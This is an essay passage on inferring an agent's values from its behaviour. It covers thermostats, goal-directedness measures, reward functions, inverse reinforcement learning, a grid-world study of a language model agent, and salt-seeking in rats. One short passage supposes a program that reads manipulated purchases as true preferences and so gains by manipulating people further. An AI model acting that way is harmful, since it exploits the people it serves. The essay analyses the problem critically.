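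The patient wants to drink, but an observer who assumed that his movements were optimal could not deduce this. This is an advantage of defining purpose by feedback rather than by fitting a utility function. But purpose as defined in 1943 specifies only a target, while a utility function must also specify trade-offs. The rules −x/2 and −x/3, for example, have the same target of 20°C but differ in how much discomfort they allow to save energy.

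Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition is "relatively vague", because it depends on how someone may interpret behaviour, but they argue that the purpose of a voluntary action is a physiological fact. In their example, someone picking up a glass selects a purpose, and the muscle movements follow automatically. Even if this is right about people, it doesn't show that the controllers have anything similar inside. The two controllers also differ in this respect, since the planning controller stores a target and a cost and derives its rule from them, while the fixed controller has only the rule.

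### The stone that wants to stay put

If any utility function is allowed, everything maximises one. A stone that stays on a hillside maximises a function that ranks staying there highest, and a stone that rolls down maximises one that ranks being at the bottom highest. The zero cost in the table is an even simpler way to make any object count as an optimiser, because every behaviour minimises it. The triviality objection to the utility account is that if stones have utility functions, then having one can't be what it is to have values.

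Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) accept the premise in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Under their basic definition, anything counts as an agent with a constant utility function. They observe that such a description leads to no false predictions, but only because it leads to no substantive ones.

They therefore require a non-trivial agent to change its policy in response to at least one change in how the rest of the world works. The stone fails this test. The planning controller passes because a weaker heater changes its rule from −0.50x to −0.59x. The fixed controller's heating varies with the temperature all day, but it fails because the rule connecting the two never changes.

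Psychologists use a similar test on animals. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which a rat learns where to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after only a little training, psychologists take this as evidence that it had a goal rather than a habit. By that standard, the fixed controller's behavior is a habit.

Jørgensen and colleagues also use their framework to separate what a system pursues from the cost-to-go it has learned. An actor-critic is a type of learning program with two parts. The critic learns to predict how much reward an action will bring, and the actor chooses actions with high predicted reward. The actor maximises predicted reward and the critic minimises its prediction errors, so neither maximises reward itself. Yet under suitable conditions one can accurately describe the pair as a single agent that does.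 A heating company that installed such a program could find a cost-to-go function by examining the critic alone, but it would have to examine the actor, the critic and the reward together to find what the program as a whole pursues.

### When does a goal help to predict?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a more general reply to the triviality objection in *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. For example, we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, we have to go back to physics to predict what it will do.

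Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a thing treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever furthers its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs, and that there is no further fact about whether it does. He applies the strategy to people, clams and chess computers, and "more modestly" to a thermostat, which on this view turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough.

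On this view, describing something in terms of goals is justified only if it improves predictions. Saying that the stone wants to stay put doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. For the fixed controller, a goal description helps little and sometimes makes predictions worse. Someone who knows the rule −x/2 can already predict everything the controller does, and someone who assumes that it minimises x² + 2u² will make a wrong prediction about the weaker heater. A goal description is useful for the planning controller, because a tenant who knows what it minimises can work out how it will behave with a heater it has never controlled before, without reading its code.

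An observer who knew every circuit could predict the planning controller without mentioning goals, so one might object that the gain only reflects the tenant's ignorance. Dennett anticipated this objection in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. He imagines a Martian who follows human affairs by physics alone. When an Earthling correctly predicts an outcome from what people believe and want, the prediction seems miraculous to the Martian, because the physical paths he has charted branch and cross in countless ways before they reach that outcome. The pattern these paths share is visible only to someone who thinks about beliefs and desires. Similarly, two planning controllers with quite different circuits would end up following the same rule after the landlord changed their heaters.

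### A mouse and a piece of cheese

Dennett gave no scale for predictive gain. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) supplies one, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Its main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. The paper's measure quantifies how strongly this behaviour supports the hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese.

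They give the cheese a utility of +1 and no cheese a utility of −1. They don't assume that a mouse with this utility function always succeeds. Instead, they consider every level of success it could have and, for each one, take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to:

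exp(β × expected utility of the action)

β measures the mouse's competence. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it approaches perfect play. Here β = log 2 predicts the mouse best, because it gives the cheese a probability of exactly 0.8.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction assigned to what the mouse did, minus the same average for blind guessing:

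[0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2] − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, though they mention that one could give the mouse that runs away a negative score.

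Multiplying the utilities by ten or adding a constant doesn't change the score. A goal that the mouse can't affect always scores zero. A constant utility function also scores zero, because it makes all actions equally good, so the best prediction is a blind guess. This removes the simplest version of the triviality objection.

The version with (u + x/2)² is harder to rule out, because a flexible enough utility function over an agent's own actions can give any fixed rule a maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues recommend using utility functions over something other than actions, such as positions in the grid or temperatures in the room, and also mention penalising complicated functions.

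Even with this restriction, the best-fitting goal may not be the one the designer had in mind. In another experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of four rows and ten columns to reach the far corner without falling off a cliff, while a simulated wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy for each version. The score for the true reward function fell as the target grew, because success became easier and therefore weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the utility function that best explained the behaviour stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the reward function that had produced it.

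The score also depends on the situations where the agent is observed. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate an agent's true goals from goals that just happen to fit its behavior, as changing the heater separated the two controllers.

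### Is any such measure objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none can be. Some of their examples are variations on the mouse in which no action is better than any other, so random behaviour looks the same as optimal behaviour. This happens when there is no cheese in the grid, when a stone craves cheese but can't move, and when a mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it turns.

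These examples are weak objections, because the measure gives all of them a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, so every mouse there would be as goal-directed as possible. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may well want cheese, but its movements there can't show that it does.

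Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is much better. A mouse that runs across the grid could want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or just to stop being hungry. New tests can rule out some of these goals, for instance by putting a yellow sponge on one side and white cheese on the other. But for any goal, we can always describe a slightly more specific one that the tests so far don't distinguish from it.

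The planning controller has the same problem. Suppose the tenant holds a candle under its thermometer in a room at 16°C. The controller starts cooling a room that is already cold. One can say that it wants a warm room and falsely believes that the room is hot, or that it wants the thermometer to read 20°C and is acting sensibly to get that reading. Its stored cost fits both descriptions, since x is just the thermometer's reading. The behaviour of a controller with a camera and a way to blow out candles might show which description fits better, but this one can't treat the room and the reading differently. So if it values anything, there may be no fact about whether it values warmth.

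Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that one can avoid such questions by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted data points and never acted to achieve anything. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the programs they used to read the weights might be at fault. By contrast, an engineer who looked inside the planning controller would easily find its cost function.

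Their broadest argument starts from Dennett. If ascribing a goal to a system is justified whenever it helps someone predict the system's behavior, then several incompatible ascriptions can be justified at once, each for its own purpose. A score would therefore describe how well somebody's model fits the system, not a property of the system itself. Dennett himself drew a different conclusion, calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" that one can discern only by adopting the intentional stance.

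Dennett is right that being relative to a model doesn't make a result subjective. Once someone has fixed the grid, the possible utility functions and the mouse's behaviour, anyone who calculates the score will get 0.19. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the calculation doesn't determine which variables to begin with. This matters because the utility account requires a particular function over particular outcomes to be the agent's own, and a high score shows only that a function from the observer's list predicts well.

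### Wolfram and Yudkowsky on wanting

A similar dispute about purposes and mechanisms came up in a conversation between the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that advanced AI threatens human survival. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published it in November 2024. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blog post about the conversation, lists "teleological vs mechanistic explanations of AI behavior" among the topics. A teleological explanation accounts for a system's behavior by the outcome the system aims at, and a mechanistic explanation by the parts and steps that produce that behavior.

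Wolfram pressed for an explanation of what "wanting" means in a machine, and was wary of attributing human qualities to a computation. Yudkowsky cared less about the word than about which outcomes a system steers towards. The planning controller's behaviour can be explained by the outcome it steers towards or by the computation it runs, and both explanations are true. It heats more because the new heater is weaker and it keeps the room close to 20°C. It also heats more because its program solved an equation and got −0.59, which is no reason to reject the first explanation.

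The two explanations differ in usefulness when the steps are hard to follow. Wolfram calls some processes computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. But we can often predict where a process will end without predicting how it gets there. A beginner playing against a strong chess program can't foresee its moves, because if he could, he would play as well as it does, but he can be almost certain that he will lose. He predicts this from the program's aim and skill, and a full list of its instructions would be of little use to him.

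According to the description of MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Wolfram questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. Agreeing on a definition of wanting wouldn't settle whether a given system has any stable aim. To find out, someone would have to change the system's circumstances, as the landlord changed the heater, and see whether it found a new way to the same result.

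## An agent in a grid whose values are inferred

An experimenter can change an agent's circumstances most easily in a grid world, a board of squares on which a program moves one step at a time and collects rewards. The experimenter knows every rule and can redraw the board at will, so any remaining uncertainty about what the agent values is not due to the complexity of its world.

### Can a reward express every aim?

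Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives at each step. If he is right, an observer who wants to know an agent's aims can look for one reward function, the rule that assigns those rewards.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis with two characters. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent who maximises whatever reward she sets. The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends on Bob's current square and action but not on his past. Alice wants Bob to keep moving in the same direction and doesn't mind which one. No Markov reward ranks the four policies that do this above all others.

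To see why, suppose the floor is so slippery that Bob may end up on any square, whichever policy he follows. If always going up and always going right both earn the highest expected total, then up and right are both best moves on every square. Bob would earn the same expected total by going up on some squares and right on others, which Alice doesn't want. The landlady who wanted the same heating setting day and night had a smaller version of this problem.

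Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that find a suitable reward function whenever one exists. They tried one on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed a lot from each other. Random sets of policies may not resemble anything a person would aim at, so the experiment doesn't show how often people's real aims lack a suitable reward function.

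Another of their results is a bigger problem for the view that values are a reward function. A task can have a suitable reward function on each of several boards but none that works on all of them. Yet an agent should be able to keep its values when it moves to a new board.

### A fifth axiom

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function over histories can represent them. One can then define the reward for a step as how much it raises the utility of the history so far. This makes the reward hypothesis trivially true, but the agent may have to remember its entire past to work out its reward.

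For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom. Let t be a single step, let A and B be two possible continuations, and let t·A be the step followed by A. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step but not on A or B. Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it. If B is an empty history with a utility of 0, this becomes:

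u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The utility of the whole history is now a reward for the first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, as in the Bellman equation.

Alice's aim violates the axiom. If Bob has just gone right, she prefers "right" to "up" as his next step, and if he has just gone up, she prefers the reverse. No discount between 0 and 1 is consistent with both preferences. But as with the landlady's preference, a utility function over histories can express her aim, so this counterexample applies only to reward functions.

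Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples is a task that specifies what Bob should do on a square he never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories. That seems fair for most tasks, but an employer may care whether a lifeguard would dive in, even on a shift when nobody needs rescuing. A utility function could represent this preference only if the outcome included the lifeguard's character.

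Some aims violate one of the original four axioms. Suppose a company wants its robot to deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking no more than one a day on average. A cautious plan delivers three parcels and breaks one, and a reckless plan delivers five and breaks two. The company prefers the cautious plan, because the reckless one exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot will stay in the garage all day if a coin lands tails. The cautious plan then delivers 1.5 parcels on average and breaks 0.5, while the reckless plan delivers 2.5 and breaks exactly 1. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers the reckless plan.

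Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such limits can violate independence. No utility function fits the company's preferences, so the utility account fails here along with the reward hypothesis. A defender could answer that the company would give up the limit once it saw this reversal and would put a price on each broken parcel instead. Perhaps it would, but its current preferences don't include that price. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) discusses other tasks of this sort that involve several objectives or risk aversion.

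A simpler objection to the reward hypothesis seems to be that people often choose irrationally. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. This protects the hypothesis, but it also means an observer can't infer people's goals from their behavior alone.

### Working backwards from a path

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, partly because, as LessWrong explains, humans and animals have no visible reward function. The problem resembles an engineer's task of working out what a heating controller minimises. Russell and Andrew Ng published solutions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their belief that a reward function gives the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

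Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of three squares: A, B and the goal. At each step it can go forward, wait or turn back, and turning back at A leaves it at A. It collects a square's reward whenever it steps onto the square or waits there, and the run ends when it reaches the goal. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The observer sees that the agent always goes forward.

Ng and Russell assume that the observed policy is optimal and that the observer knows how the board works. If a₁ is the action that the agent takes, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a:

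(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each square, γ is the discount, and I is the identity matrix. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from each square to each other square under a₁ and a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the agent collects starting from each square if it follows its policy. So the inequality means that the observed action leads, on average, to squares at least as valuable as any other action would. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the inequality from the Bellman equation in a few lines.

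For the corridor it reduces to two conditions:

R(B) ≤ 0.1 × R(goal)

R(A) ≤ 0.1 × R(B) + 0.09 × R(goal)

A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere satisfies both. But the agent might also enjoy being at B. A reward of 0.1 for every step there would add up to 1 over an endless stay, no better than going to the goal at once. It might instead dislike A and B and feel nothing about the goal. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequality, just as a cost of zero fitted any heating controller.

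Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the candidates. Their method favors a reward function that makes the observed action much better than the next best one, with a cap on the size of the rewards. It also penalizes reward functions in proportion to the total size of their rewards, so that most squares end up with no reward.

Ng and Russell tested this on a five-by-five grid. According to Shaz-5's later reconstruction, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, the agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right one, where it stays, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead of the chosen one. Only one square actually carried a reward. The Gradient reports that the recovered reward function became simpler as Ng and Russell raised the penalty.

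### Agents that make mistakes

An optimal agent in the corridor never turns back, so a single step backwards would rule out a reward of 1 at the goal. Later methods allow for mistakes by assuming the agent is noisily rational, which means it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value). MacDermott and colleagues used the same formula for the mouse. With a reward of 1 at the goal, going forward from B is worth 1, waiting is worth 0.9 and turning back is worth 0.81. If β is 10, the agent goes forward 66% of the time, waits 24% of the time and turns back 10% of the time.

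Under this model, an agent's mistakes are evidence about its values, because it should make mistakes that lose little reward more often than ones that lose a lot. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe one version of the model as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time. Ramachandran and Amir compute a probability for each possible reward function, rather than a single answer, based on the agent's actions and the observer's prior beliefs. If two reward functions predict the same actions equally well, observing those actions doesn't change their relative probabilities.

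### Seeking the goal or avoiding delay

Programmers sometimes add rewards, which Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs", to help an agent learn rather than to define its goal. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell developed potential-based shaping, a way to add such rewards without changing which policies are best. The programmer gives each square a number called its potential. Every move earns an extra reward equal to 0.9 times the next square's potential, minus the current square's potential.

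Suppose the original reward is 1 for arriving at the goal. The agent can then expect 0.9 from A and 1 from B, and nothing more once it has arrived. Using these values as potentials gives:

| Move | Original reward | Extra reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| B to the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Waiting at A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
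| Waiting at B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.10 | −0.10 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

An agent with the original reward seeks the goal, while one with the new reward gets no reward for arriving and keeps moving only to avoid the penalty for delay. Both go straight to the goal. An observer can't distinguish them by their mistakes either. Under the new reward, the values of the three actions at B are 0, −0.10 and −0.19, each 1 lower than before, so a noisily rational agent still goes forward 66% of the time.

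Ng and Russell's rules choose between these two kinds of agent, but for a bad reason. If the run ends at the goal, the cap is 1 and the penalty is 0.5 for each unit of reward, the rules assign −1 to A and B and 0 to the goal, which describes an agent that avoids delay. Changing the penalty never makes the rules reward only the goal in this case. If the agent instead stays at the goal and keeps collecting its reward, a penalty of 1.5 yields a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, which describes an agent that seeks the goal. The result depends on how the observer models the time after the agent arrives, even though the agent's walk along the corridor is the same.

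The utility account handles this example well because it identifies values with a ranking of whole histories. Over a complete run, all the potentials cancel except the starting square's, so from A the new total is always 0.9 lower than the original. Going straight to the goal scores 0 instead of 0.9, and waiting at A forever scores −0.9 instead of 0. This only moves the zero point, so both agents have the same utility function over these histories and differ only in how it is divided into steps.

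"Seeking the goal" and "avoiding delay" still suggest different behaviour on a new board. Suppose the experimenter adds an emergency exit next to A, and taking it ends the run. An agent that cares only about the goal walks past the exit, while one that cares only about delay would be just as happy to leave as to reach the goal. The original corridor had no exit, so the rewards inferred from it don't determine how the agent ranks leaving.

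De Font-Reaulx raises a related problem about means and ends. Someone who sees Miriam get her flu injection could infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning, strictly speaking, recovers people's preferences, which already include what they expect to follow from an outcome, and not the rewards that produced those preferences. The corridor's shaped rewards also include expected consequences, since the programmer computed them from what the agent could expect to earn later.

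### Wanting the goal, hating it and wanting nothing

Noisy rationality assumes that mistakes are random, but many are systematic. A delivery robot with an outdated map might turn into the same dead end every morning. An observer who treats these mistakes as random will conclude that the robot likes the dead end. To avoid this, she has to infer how the robot plans as well as what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine both an agent's reward function and its planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and errors. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy.

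In the corridor, one agent might like the goal and plan well. Another might hate the goal, with a reward of −1 for reaching it, and always choose the action that is worst by its own standards. A third might want nothing and go forward anyway. All three go straight to the goal. A helper built to serve the agent would get opposite instructions from the first two descriptions and none from the third. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that the helper can't rule out a large loss by being cautious. Whatever it does, it loses at least half as much as it possibly could under some reward function consistent with everything it has observed.

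They compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is misleading because a person's wants are facts about her, whether or not anyone ought to satisfy them. The theorem describes a gap between someone's behaviour and its causes, and evidence about the causes could narrow it.

### Is the simplest explanation right?

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference rules out the agent that hates the goal and plans perversely, which seems very complicated. They measure the complexity of a planner and a reward function as the length of the shortest program that generates both.

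Reversing the reward and the planner takes only two extra minus signs, so the agent that hates the goal is about as simple as the sensible one. The agent that wants nothing is never much more complex either, because its program needs only two short lines added to the sensible agent's. The first applies the sensible agent's planner to its reward function, which produces the agent's behaviour. The second defines a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour, and this planner is paired with a reward of zero.

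In a large maze, "find the shortest path to the goal" is much shorter than a list of moves, but this doesn't favor the explanation that the agent wants to reach the goal. The planner of an agent that wants nothing can contain the same search. The goal is then part of the planner instead of the reward function, and the program is about as long as before.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is considerably more complex than the odd ones. An accurate planner would need to include, for example, how much irrelevant numbers raise what people will pay, and why this effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. They have not proved the conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity does not favour the explanation that the agent likes the goal over the explanation that it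 hates the goal, because the two are about equally long.

### Redrawing the board

Armstrong and Mindermann report that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can learn more about an optimal agent by watching it in many environments. Observing its behaviour in every environment that could be built from the same squares determines its reward function, apart from the function's zero point and unit.

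To compare the reward at B with those at A and the goal, an experimenter can give the agent a choice between two actions. One keeps it at B forever. The other sends it permanently to the goal with probability p, and otherwise permanently to A. The value of p at which the agent switches from one action to the other shows where B's reward lies between the other two, just as the raffle tickets showed where the motorcycle lay between the umbrella and the car.

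However, the agent that likes the goal and the one that hates it behave identically on every board, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh's method excludes the second agent only because it assumes that the agent acts optimally.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the other requirements, which are also demanding: the agent must see everything relevant, maximise utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. They doubt that agents built from language models meet these conditions. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between the real environment and the agent's model of it strictly limit what the agent's behaviour reveals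 about its goals.

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, on boards from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The prompt showed the model the whole board and told it to reach a goal square. All its moves were optimal on boards without walls, but only 66.6% were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating the board, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to a particular layout.

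They then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in about two thirds of runs.

A method that assumed noisy rationality would probably infer a small positive reward for the key. But the model may not value keys at all. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it has learned to associate them with progress in games. It could therefore falsely expect the key to be useful, or be drawn towards the key without expecting anything from it, which would be a flaw in its planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that any agent's behaviour is compatible with different values, but here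 the rival explanations are all plausible.

### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate what looking inside an agent could add. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

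Alice may want to win the money and infer from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the tens. The two motives here have exactly opposite reward functions. If Alice were a program, though, an engineer could check whether it calls when it calculates from the cards that it will probably win or when it judges from Bob's behaviour that it will probably lose.

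This works only if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest. Brains and the internal signals of a language model have no labels. Arghal and colleagues tried to add labels using probes, small classifiers that they trained to reconstruct the board from the model's internal activity. Their best probe identified about 70–76% of the squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest boards.

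They then calculated which moves would have been best if the reconstructed board had been the real one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real board were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model often pursued the goal sensibly but with an inaccurate picture of the board. The evidence is weakened by the fact that random moves would also match some of the time, since two of the four possible moves on an open board often lead towards the goal. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real board slightly better than the reconstructed one.

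Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information that the probes read by replacing parts of its internal activity with activity from boards where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once and at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. They conclude that a causal link between this information and the model's moves remains to be established.

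Even a perfect reconstruction of the board would show only the model's beliefs, not its values. It would show that the model represents where the goal is, but a model that had to avoid the goal would also need to represent this. To tell whether a model seeks or avoids the goal, an engineer would have to find whatever makes some squares attractive to the model, then show that changing it changes where the model goes.

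### Assuming that agents are mostly sensible

People often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour and which wants are likely, and that people didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. Two examples are noisy rationality and the rationality that Dennett's intentional stance assumes. Some researchers start from noisy rationality and let their model of the planner adapt to systematic errors.

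The utility account already contains an assumption of this kind, since a function counts as an agent's values only if the agent maximises it. An agent that hates the goal and always picks the worst action by its own standards maximises the reverse of the function attributed to it, so on this account it values reaching the goal. Defenders can therefore dismiss the perverse agent as a misdescription. An agent that wants nothing is harder to dismiss, because the fixed heating controller is one.

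The assumption is also less helpful for agents that only partly succeed. The delivery robot doesn't maximise the number of parcels it delivers, because it keeps driving into a dead end. If its values are whatever it does maximise, they include visiting the dead end. If the visits are errors, we need some reason for calling them errors other than that the robot doesn't maximise them.

Advertising is a less artificial example. A program shows someone a manipulative advert and she buys the product. The program could infer that she really likes the product, or that the advert made her act against her own preferences. Both descriptions fit her purchase, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how to express each as a planner with a reward function. A program that uses the first description can make people's apparent preferences easier to satisfy by manipulating them more.

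She could tell the program which of her purchases were mistakes, but people's judgements about their own rationality aren't stable. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's problem and found that they disagreed about which answer was rational. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. An observer who relied on those participants to identify their errors would have inferred different preferences before and after the argument.

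## A salt-starved rat and an unwilling addict

Neuroscientists can't ask a rat which of its choices were mistakes, as Slovic and Tversky could ask people, but they can change its body chemistry overnight and then record what it does and how its brain responds. A rat also very probably has feelings, unlike a heating controller. This makes rats a useful test of the special-case claim that human values differ from other agents' values only in their content and in how the brain implements them.

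### A lever that predicts salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with metal levers that slid out of a wall. Whenever one lever appeared, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed another lever, and nothing followed a third. The solutions arrived whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

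After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers again without any solutions. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although this salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

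When the rats tasted the salt solution again later that day, it produced 40 times as many of the reactions that rats show to pleasant tastes, such as sticking out their tongues, as on any earlier day. Once their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, even though they hadn't tasted the solution since.

Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, had already done a similar experiment with sounds instead of levers. They recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, and concluded that the brain can recalculate a cue's attraction by combining a new bodily state with what the animal already knows about the cue. Chang, Smedley and colleagues (2017), in *Optogenetic Inhibition of Ventral Pallidum Neurons Impairs Context-Driven Salt Seeking*, used light to suppress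 neurons in this region. This impaired the rats' search for salt, which is evidence that activity there helps cause the search.

### Why past rewards can't explain it

Many theories of learning and addiction hold that a cue attracts an animal because of the rewards that followed it in the past. On such a theory, the salt lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats had tasted salt several times in their new state. Robinson and Berridge explain the sudden reversal with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Slightly simplified, a cue's attraction is:

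V = r + log κ + γV′

Here r is the value the rat has learned, κ represents its current bodily state, and γV′ is the discounted value of whatever comes next. While the rat is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose r is −2 and nothing of value follows. If salt deficiency raises κ to 55, log κ is about 4, and the lever's attraction rises from −2 to +2 without any new learning.

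The same addition would also make the control lever attractive, but the rats ignored it. So κ can apply only to cues for salt, and the rat must remember that the salt lever predicts saltiness, not just something bad. Miriam and Nora both valued their vaccination at 10, and we couldn't tell from that number alone which of them would lose interest if the vaccine stopped working. Similarly, the rat's brain couldn't tell from a score of −2 alone which of its dislikes to revise.

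The experiment is therefore evidence against equating an animal's values with a cost-to-go function learned from experience. It doesn't refute the utility account, because an outcome can include the state of the animal's body. Getting salt when the body needs it is then a different outcome from getting salt when the body has enough, and physiology gives an independent reason to distinguish them.

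*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models the appetite in roughly this way. It gives a reinforcement learning agent a drive function, which measures how far the body is from its ideal condition. As a simple illustration, let the drive be the square of the sodium error, like the heating controller's penalty for discomfort, and let the reward be the amount by which the drive falls. A dose that adds two units of sodium then has these effects:

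| Sodium error before | Error after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| −3 | −1 | 9 | 1 | +8 |

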